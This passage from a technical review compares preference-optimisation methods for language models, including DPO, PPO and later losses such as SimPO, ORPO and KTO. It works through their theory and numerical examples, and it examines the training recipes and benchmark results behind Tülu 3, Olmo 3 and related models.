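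The number of preference pairs does not matter, because both methods use the same ones. Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. A reward model summarises the preference data, so it can lose information but cannot add any, and responses that the policy writes itself contain no new human judgements. On this view, PPO's extra steps are unnecessary. Yet they note that online methods usually do better in published comparisons, so at least one of the conditions must fail by enough to affect the results.

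### Where theory says they part

First, the policy may be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then settles on the closest set of implicit rewards the policy can express, and which set is closest depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first more likely only by making the second less likely. At the starting point, $\theta = 0$, the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. The first wins most of these comparisons, so DPO raises $\theta$. With beta at 2, $\theta$ ends near 0.5, the probability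 of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward drops to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would move $\theta$ to about −0.33 and raise the average to 2.13. More data of the same kind would not help DPO, because the example already assumes unlimited, correct labels.

Limits on the reward model have the opposite effect. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse all four combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

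| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either |

They argue that the second row is more realistic than the third when the two models are similar in size, because a policy is a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability it gives the first token must reflect how good all the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to generate them.

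Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Reinforcement learning beat an online version of DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they instead froze most of the reward model. Freezing layers imposes the limits that the theory is about, so the test confirms the direction of each effect but doesn't show which limit constrains an ordinary chat model.

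The methods can also give different results because data are finite, even when the reward model and the policy could both represent the true preferences. Swamy and colleagues suggest that for many tasks it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from few preference pairs, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Of the explanations they tested on a summarisation task, this one had the least evidence against it.

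Shi and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for an artificial task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's squared error in estimating the reward scales as $d/n$, while a reward model fitted by searching for the few relevant features can reach roughly $(k\log d)/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, these errors are about $1{,}000/n$ and $69/n$.

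But achieving this rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is impractical at scale. The computationally efficient estimator's guaranteed error shrinks only with $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and in that range the efficient estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The proof therefore shows that a statistical advantage can exist, but not that ordinary reward-model training obtains it. The paper's GPT-2 runs with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs give somewhat stronger support, because an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

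Finally, the methods differ in which responses the data must cover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a result by Song and colleagues that losses on fixed pairs need data covering the responses of every policy training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the best policy. This fits the three-response example in which the third response could take any share of the probability. But the fresh responses generated in online training help only if the reward model scores them sensibly, and they may be quite unlike the pairs it learned from.

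### Applying the proofs to chat models

These theorems compare where training would end if it ran to completion. For DPO on pairs with single labels, that point can be infinitely far away, and developers train only briefly towards it. The released policy depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and when training stops, none of which appear in the theorems.

The proofs of a gap also mostly show that one method loses on some task, without estimating how often such tasks occur or how large the loss would be on a mixture of coding, advice and casual questions. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis is accurate when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, but chat recipes often set beta at 0.1 or lower. All of this work defines "better" as a higher value of one true reward function, but users who disagree don't share such a function, and a judge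 model that favours long or bold text has a different one.

PPO can do worse in practice than theory predicts, as an early experiment shows. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. Shi and colleagues cite the paper's results as a case where DPO won because PPO's reward model was weak. But DPO also beat the PPO runs that received the true reward, where Shi and colleagues' theory predicts that reinforcement learning should do at least as well. The most likely explanation is that PPO did not reach its optimum.

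## Losses that drop the reference model, the pair or the separate fine-tuning stage

DPO removes the reward model but still needs a frozen reference model, two responses to each prompt and usually an SFT stage beforehand. The reference model takes up memory or adds computing time, pairs are harder to collect than single ratings, and a separate SFT stage is another training run with its own settings. Later losses drop one or more of these requirements. SLiC-HF and RRHF, which appeared at about the same time as DPO, do not use a reference model.

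### Hinge and listwise ranking losses

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) compares the total log-probabilities of two responses. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y^*\mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It decreases linearly until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, then stays at zero, so a pair that already has this margin contributes no gradient to this term. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on a good answer $y^*$, taken from the SFT data or from the top-ranked candidates. Because the loss has no reference model, this second term has to keep the policy close to sensible text.

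Using total log-probabilities penalises long responses. In the worked pair, the total is −56 for the chosen response and −34 for the rejected one, which is half as long. With $\delta$ at 1, the hinge term is therefore 23.

RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) can train on more than two responses, ranked by a reward model. Whenever a worse response has a higher average log-probability per token than a better one, the loss grows by the difference. This ranking term has no margin, so it is zero whenever the order is right, however small the gap. RRHF also adds SFT on the best response. In the worked pair, the averages of −1.4 and −1.7 are in the right order, so only the SFT term trains the model.

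RRHF breaks a ranking into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives a probability to the whole ranking. For responses numbered from best to worst,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The formula describes a judge who picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks the first response with probability 67% and then the second with probability 73%, so the full ranking has probability 49%. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. DPO's implicit reward can replace the score because the partition function again cancels. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) uses average log-probabilities in a loss of this form and scales each gap by the difference in reward.

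Listwise losses waste less data. Tülu 3's pipeline keeps only two of its four graded answers, while a ranking of all four contains six comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi also cite a proof that when annotators differ in their preferences, identifying the mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise comparisons can't reveal it. Even with such rankings, a Plackett-Luce loss would not recover the mixture, since it gives each response a single score. The drawback of listwise losses is that every prompt needs several ranked responses, and each training step must process all of them.

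### SimPO and length-normalised DPO

SimPO (simple preference optimization) combines RRHF's average log-probability with DPO's logistic function and adds a margin. If $\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the average over the $|y|$ tokens of a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_c)-\beta\,\ell(y_r)-\gamma\big).$$

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives two reasons for dropping the reference model. The reference model takes extra memory and compute, and DPO's implicit reward does not match the average log-probability, which the paper considers approximately what guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. The second argument is fairly loose, because although beam search ranks texts by their averages, a chat model normally samples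 one token at a time, without comparing finished responses.

For the worked pair, with beta at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the expression inside the sigmoid is −2.8 + 3.4 − 1 = −0.4, and the loss is 0.91. The loss was 1.17 under the reference model, where the averages were −1.5 and −1.6. The gradient weight is 60% of its maximum, compared with 35% for DPO on the same pair with beta at 0.1. SimPO therefore still gives a large weight to a pair that is already in the right order. The weight falls to 50% only when the gap between the averages reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 here, and the current gap is 0.3.

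Dividing by length matters much more without a reference model. If SimPO used total log-probabilities, the rejected response would again be three billion times as probable as the chosen one, and the loss would be 45. If the rejected response's probability stayed the same, the chosen one would need an average log-probability of −0.85 per token to match it, which means raising its typical token probability from 25% to 43%. Training on such pairs teaches the model to make long text more probable, whatever its quality. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

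DPO corrects for length indirectly, because a long response has a low total log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and the ratio cancels much of this effect. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses and found 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The correlation poorly predicts answer length, though, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

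SimPO's main drawback is that nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Average log-probabilities of −2.4 for the chosen response and −2.7 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1.4 and −1.7, although the model has become much less likely to write either response. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the model's robustness to limit the drift. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but accept that the model could in principle degenerate while the loss is low. Larger margins lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses.

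SimPO, which drops the reference model, cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. DPO can match SimPO's peak memory if the developer runs the reference model separately, which is possible because the preference pairs are fixed.

Length-normalised DPO, which Tülu 3's developers chose, keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

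$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so a longer response contributes more to the gradient. Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response removes this advantage, to keep long responses from dominating training. In the worked pair, the log-ratios of +4 and −2 become +0.1 and −0.1 per token.

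Length-normalised DPO can be rearranged into SimPO with a different margin for each pair, equal to beta times the gap between the reference model's average per-token log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. In the worked pair, with beta at 2, that margin is 0.2 instead of 1. Length-normalised DPO therefore rewards improvement over the reference model, while SimPO sets the same absolute target gap for every pair. If the reference model strongly prefers the rejected response, length-normalised DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still prefers it too, which is not possible with SimPO. This is an advantage of SimPO when the preference label is right, but a risk when the label is wrong.

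### ORPO

Training only on good answers also makes bad answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, because both are written as dialogue and the SFT loss has no term that penalizes the rejected ones.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds such a term to the SFT loss and trains directly from the base model. With $p(y)=e^{\ell(y)}$, the typical probability of a token in the response, the loss is

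$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_c)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)}-\log\frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right).$$

*RainbowPO* (2024) likens ORPO to contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which also combines SFT with a preference term and has no reference model. CPO uses total log-probabilities, whereas ORPO divides them by length and uses odds.

In the worked pair, the typical token probabilities of 0.25 and 0.18 correspond to odds of 0.33 and 0.22. The log-odds differ by 0.38, so the preference term is 0.52 before weighting, and the SFT term is 1.4. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for their Mistral models, which reduces the preference term to about 0.05 of a total loss of 1.45 and makes ORPO mostly SFT with a mild penalty.

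Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a plain ratio of probabilities to suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet learned the chat format. They drew pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and showed that the log-odds differ by more than the log-probabilities do, so a milder contrast is enough to lower the loss. This effect is larger when the text is more predictable. In the worked pair, the log-odds gap is 0.38 and the log-probability gap is 0.30. With token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the gaps would be 0.81 and 0.12.

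ORPO needs two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four, and it skips a training stage. But it must use the same examples and learning rate to teach both the chat format and preferences. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, separate the two again by running SFT first and then training on the odds term alone. They argue that the extra SFT term may be redundant because the odds term, written out in full, already contains $-\log p(y_c)$. However, the full expression also contains a part that offsets this, so doubling the odds of both responses leaves the odds term unchanged but lowers the SFT loss. The odds term therefore cannot replace the SFT term for a base model, though a separate SFT stage can.

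### KTO and APO

Users of a chat product often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down, and DPO cannot learn from such a rating. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) can. It uses DPO's log-ratio, $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$ instead of with a second response. In the form that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, recommend by default, the loss is

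$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big]\ \text{for a good response},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h(y))\big)\big]\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

The reference point, $z_0$, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training crudely makes all responses to a prompt more probable, $z_0$ should rise too and cancel the gain for the good response. Measuring the divergence properly would require sampling new responses, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased and requires an extra forward pass, but no gradient is computed through it.

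The shape of KTO's loss comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Their experiments found that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO's default weights are equal. When good and bad examples are unequal in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that the good ones count 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, the weight on good examples, $\lambda_D$, would be 10 to 15 and the weight on bad examples, $\lambda_U$, would be 1. They suggest shifting the balance towards bad examples for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

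DPO's gradient is largest on badly misranked pairs, whereas KTO's fades at both extremes. A response marked good therefore has little effect in KTO if the policy has made it very improbable. This protects the model from wrong labels, but may also stop it from learning hard examples that are labelled correctly.

When raters disagree, KTO follows the majority without limit. If 80% of them mark a response good and the reference point stays fixed, the average loss keeps falling as the response becomes more probable. DPO stops when the gap in implicit reward between the two responses reproduces the 80% split. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that DPO can therefore leave the minority's choice more probable, if the reference model favoured that choice strongly enough. With beta at 0.1, the reference model would have to favour it by a factor of about a million, but the probabilities of whole responses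 of different lengths often differ by that much. The drawback of KTO's behaviour is that the size of the majority affects how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up.

KTO can also use existing preference data by marking each chosen response good and each rejected one bad, an assumption Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive. A rejected response may be a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one, and the conversion then teaches the model to avoid it.

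Anchored preference optimization (APO) keeps the pair but scores each response separately against the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the loss for its APO-Zero version as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}Zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta h(y_c)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta h(y_r)\big).$$

The anchor is zero, the value of $h$ when the policy matches the reference model. The loss explicitly pushes the probability of the chosen response above its starting value and that of the rejected response below, which addresses the falling probability of chosen responses under DPO. It still needs a reference model and pairs, and it raises the probability of the chosen response even when the policy can already write something better.

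### Sorting the losses

Most of these losses differ in whether they use a reference model, how they score a response, and whether they compare the scores or adjust each one separately.

| Loss | Reference model | Score | Use of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Yes | Log-ratio | Pairwise |
| Length-normalised DPO | Yes | Log-ratio per token | Pairwise |
| SLiC-HF, CPO | No | Total log-probability | Pairwise |
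| RRHF | No | Average log-probability | Pairwise, over a ranked list |
| PRO | No | Average log-probability | Listwise |
| SimPO | No | Average log-probability | Pairwise |
| ORPO | No | Log-odds | Pairwise |
| KTO, APO-Zero | Yes | Log-ratio | Pointwise |

SLiC-HF, CPO, RRHF and ORPO also include an SFT term, and PRO is often trained alongside one. Only KTO accepts unpaired responses, so a pointwise loss can still require pairs.

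Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise one. In the earlier variant of the worked pair, both responses lose probability (log-ratios of −4 and −10), and DPO's loss stays the same. Under KTO, with beta at 0.1 and the reference point held at 1, the loss on the chosen response would rise from 0.43 to 0.62, but the loss on the rejected response would fall from 0.43 to 0.25. The fall offsets most of the rise, so a pointwise loss only weakly discourages lowering the probability of both responses.

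A model tends to score all responses to some prompts high and all responses to others low. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity to change these overall levels, even for pairs already in the right order, while pairwise losses leave more capacity for the pairs that are still wrong. Mathematically, the two kinds of loss respond differently when both scores in a pair shift by the same amount, but it is only a hypothesis that this uses up capacity in a real chat model.

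### Differences that are only notation

Some losses with different names or formulas train a model identically. If KTO's reference point is zero and its weights are equal, its loss on a pair equals APO-Zero's plus 1, a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a zero reference point when the SFT stage has already used the good responses, so the two methods can be identical in practice. SimPO without a margin is the same as length-normalised DPO with a reference model that gives every token the same probability, because the reference terms cancel.

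In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) looks for such overlaps systematically. An algorithm breaks a pairwise loss into the score added to each response, the weight on each pair, and the function applied to the resulting gap, then reduces these to a standard form. It reduced 25 of 33 methods to 14 distinct forms. Ten methods, including several derived from game theory, shared DPO's form. The algorithm could not reduce KTO because KTO's weights depend on where each response lies relative to the reference point.

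Two losses are "equivalent" here if they agree on which response ranks higher, though Gaikwad notes that their gradients and the models they produce can still differ. SimPO and ORPO fall into the same class because a higher average log-probability always means higher odds. Yet in the worked pair their preference terms are 0.91 and 0.52, only SimPO has a margin, and only ORPO includes SFT. The classification also looks inconsistent, because it separates IPO from DPO although both rank responses by the same log-ratio. It is more useful for questioning whether a loss is new than for predicting which losses will train the same model.

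Raheja and Pochhi write the DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF losses as logistic, squared and hinge functions, respectively, of beta times the log-ratio gap. This unified formula hides a difference because it adds a reference model to SLiC-HF, while the original compares plain log-probabilities.

### Why beta has no common scale

Beta multiplies a difference in scores before the sigmoid, so its effect depends on the size of that difference. In the worked pair, the difference is 6 for DPO, 0.2 for length-normalised DPO, 0.3 for SimPO and 0.38 for ORPO. DPO adds up changes over every token, while the other three use averages. For responses of about 300 tokens, a beta of 0.003 on totals is roughly equivalent to 0.9 on averages.

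The best beta differs between losses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately on an 8B Llama model, it was 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO's odds term and 1.0 for SimPO. The best value for a single loss also depends on the task and the model. DPO's best beta was 0.05 for a 3B model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

Using the same beta for both methods would therefore handicap at least one of them. With beta at 2, DPO's gradient weight on the worked pair would fall to about six millionths of its maximum, and DPO would learn almost nothing more from that pair. With beta at 0.1 and no margin, SimPO's weight would stay near half its maximum for almost any realistic gap, so easy and hard pairs would count about equally, even at a higher learning rate.

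The meaning of beta also varies between sources. Raheja and Pochhi's version of the IPO loss has a target gap of $1/\beta$, twice that of the original at the same beta. Some software calls ORPO's $\lambda$ "beta", though it weights the preference term from outside the sigmoid. In DPO, a high beta also keeps the ideal policy near the reference model. The SimPO and ORPO losses have no reference model, so a high beta does not guarantee this.

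A fair comparison needs a separate search range for each loss, wide enough that the best value does not lie at its edge. Meng and colleagues tried DPO betas from 0.01 to 0.1 and SimPO betas of 2.0 and 2.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that the best DPO betas for 7B and 8B models were 0.005 and 0.003, both below that range. The two groups used different training settings, so the first search did not necessarily miss DPO's best result. SimPO's range may also have been too narrow, since Meng and colleagues mention that a beta of 10 worked better in some settings.

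## What released recipes chose and what their developers measured

The proofs compare end points that chat training rarely reaches, so the size of each effect has to be measured in trained models. Released recipes are the oldest evidence of this kind, and a few developers also published trials in which they varied the data. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for open recipes, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) updates it. Meta used a more elaborate procedure for Llama 3, which *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines. The table compares these three recipes with four others.

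UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 grades four models' answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check of each answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem.

| Recipe | Base model | SFT data | Preference prompts | Source of responses | Judge | Objective | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
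| Zephyr (2023) | Mistral 7B | About 200,000 UltraChat dialogues | UltraFeedback | Other models | GPT-4 | DPO | None |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Llama 2, up to 70B | Mix of public instruction datasets | UltraFeedback | Other models | GPT-4 | DPO | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Llama 3 | Includes answers picked by a reward model | Meta's own collection | Recent Llama models | Human annotators | DPO | Six rounds of the whole cycle |
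| Tülu 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Public and synthetic mix | SFT prompts, user chats, UltraFeedback, added constraints | Other models and its own SFT model | GPT-4o | Length-normalised DPO | RLVR |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | SmolLM3 3B | 22 datasets, 1.8 billion tokens | Tülu 3's, plus a reasoning set | Tülu 3's; Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | GPT-4o; model size | APO | Model merging |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 2.15 million prompts | About 260,000, mostly from the SFT pool | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B; a pool of models | Model size; GPT-4.1 | DPO | RLVR |
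| Rufus-Air (2026) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, 106B | 9.0 million examples | 75,815 from HH-RLHF | The policy | An open 8B reward model | GRPO with a length penalty | None, but six RL stages come before |

### The recipes of 2023 and early 2024

Zephyr took little computation to train. Tunstall and colleagues ran one pass of SFT and three passes of DPO with beta at 0.1, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. They first trained a model on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model made capitalisation errors and, when users asked how to clean a car, replied that it had no personal experiences, so the team cut the set to about 200,000 dialogues.

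The team paired the highest-graded answer with a random one of the others, as Tülu 3 later did. It chose a random answer instead of always taking the worst one to make the pairs more varied and harder to separate, though the Olmo 3 developers later found that taking the worst answer worked better for them. The model performed terribly when the team applied DPO directly to the base model without SFT. The recipe aimed only at helpfulness and included no safety training.

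Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, applied much the same method to Llama 2 and showed that DPO also worked well on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 had more steps. Lambert and Timbers describe six rounds, each beginning with a reward model. The current policy generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best for SFT, and DPO followed. The best models from one round supplied data for the next. The reward model only filtered answers, so there was no PPO-style reinforcement learning. But the repeated rounds kept the training data closer to the current policy than a fixed public dataset such as UltraFeedback can.

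### Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 developers used most of their preference experiments to compare choices of prompts. They began with 96,911 pairs whose responses all came from other models and 19,444 pairs in which one response came from their own SFT model, then tried adding other sources. Across fourteen trial mixes for the 8B model, the average benchmark score ran from 60.5 to 62.3. This 1.8-point range is well beyond the 0.3-point spread between seeds of the 8B SFT model, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it, if DPO runs vary about as much. Neighbouring mixes often differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so their order means little.

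The mix they released for the 8B model averaged 62.0. The best mix averaged 62.3 and differed only in leaving out about 20,000 pairs for precise instruction following. For these pairs, GPT-4o loosens one of a prompt's constraints, and the answer to the looser prompt becomes the rejected response. With the dough prompt, the rewrite might allow 200 words, and a good 150-word answer would then be rejected in favour of one under 80 words. These pairs raised IFEval noticeably, and the developers accepted the lower average. Similar sets for maths and code did not improve the scores they targeted.

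In a second attempt to improve instruction following, the developers took more than 66,000 pairs with added constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 in which a program confirmed that the chosen response met them. This filtered set raised IFEval by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average, so the final mix contains unfiltered pairs instead. The gain was apparently small because the rejected response may also have met the constraints, although *Tulu 3* doesn't test that explanation.

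More pairs helped only when they came with new prompts. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can be paired in several ways, and the developers used these pairings to expand the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding a prompt. The average score stayed about the same, and scores on AlpacaEval and two other tests fell slightly. Adding distinct prompts raised scores.

The choice of judge made less difference. Five judge models labelled the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the developers trained a model on each set of labels.

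| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The results spanned only 0.7 points, so the developers could reasonably choose a judge based on cost and speed, as they did. The test compared judges of broadly similar ability on a small dataset, so it does not show that a weak judge would do as well.

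The best mix beat plain UltraFeedback by 1.8 points with the 8B model and 3.3 points with the 70B model. The developers suggest that the larger model gained more because weaker models wrote most of UltraFeedback's answers. This is a guess, since the two mixes also differ in size, prompts and judge.

The developers tested the choice of loss on a smaller scale. They compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO using an early SFT checkpoint and UltraFeedback, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint overall. They then tuned only that loss further, which is a sensible way to build a model but provides little evidence of how the other two would have done with the final data. Once the data and settings were fixed, DPO training for the 8B model took 10 hours on 8 GPUs.

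### SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 Instruct

By 2025, open developers could get strong answers to almost any prompt, but they struggled to find rejected responses that were bad enough. The recipes for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both use an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the preferred response and one from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the rejected response. They assume the larger model's answer is better and don't use a judge to check.

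SmolLM3 uses such pairs for its reasoning mode and Tülu 3's dataset for ordinary chat. Hugging Face chose APO because it beat DPO in internal tests, but published no figures for that comparison. The resulting model also did worse on very long inputs. The developers mainly blamed an earlier stage of reasoning training, and noted that the preference examples were limited to 24,000 tokens. To repair the damage, they averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint in a ratio of 9 to 1, so a released model's behaviour can depend on steps other than training.

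The Olmo 3 developers first tried to update the Tülu 3 pipeline by using better models to write answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them. *Olmo 3* reports the result for a 7B development model, alongside the later changes.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the previous Olmo release | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
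| GPT-judged pairs, updated models and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer as rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B against 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-judged and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Better models and a better judge did not raise the average. The developers attribute this to how little the chosen and rejected responses differed, now that nearly all the answers were good. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse added 2 points.

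The 12-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 in the third row is somewhat suspect, because it came when GPT-4.1, which also judges that benchmark, began labeling the training pairs.

Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the largest average gain, 2.8 points over the Qwen3 pairs alone, and the developers conclude that the two kinds complement each other. But more than two thirds of that gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose 17 points. Without it, the combination still looks best, but its average gain on the other eight benchmarks is only about 1 point, with IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 up and three others slightly down.

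The final dataset also has 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In half of them, a model continues the original prompt with follow-up requests, and in the other half it adds related questions or paraphrases as earlier turns. Each conversation has two versions that differ only in the assistant's last reply, so the preference is clearly about that reply.

Both ways of making pairs favour long answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and for the Qwen3 pairs the figure was 564. A model trained on such data learns to write longer answers. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, but did not limit it in the other pairs. They tried several cutoffs and chose one partly by reading the answers.

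The length filter made answers much shorter and lowered scores on maths tests, where long working helps, but staff almost always preferred the shorter answers. After the later reinforcement learning stage, the model with the filter also scored higher than the one without it, and its training was steadier. The developers conjecture that at 7B a concise model makes better use of that stage's limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about building Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) add that one development model did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they also traced to length bias. No published scores separate the effect of the 100-token limit from the other choices.

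With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic test rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition kept rising. The developers therefore tuned dataset size as they would the learning rate. The best mix of prompts was also hard to predict, and adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. The developers compared nine hand-built mixes with a nearly uniform random sample and chose the best.

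Olmo 3 also shows what preference training contributes when it is no longer the last stage. The scores below are for the released Instruct models after each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
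| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it, lowering the 32B model's score by 10 points. Both stages improved results on competition-style mathematics. Instruction following changed little until the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards it directly. The suite does not test sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so these results would not show an increase in it.

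### Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues put preference training at the end of their pipeline. They reasoned that a policy can exploit a learned reward model more easily than a program that checks answers, so it should train against the reward model as briefly as possible. The earlier stages had also made answers longer without making them more useful, and had included no check for harmful or incoherent replies.

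Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers. They trained with GRPO and scored the answers with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. This method needs only the prompts from a preference dataset, so they ignored the recorded responses and labels during training.

They considered three sources of prompts and scored the recorded responses first.

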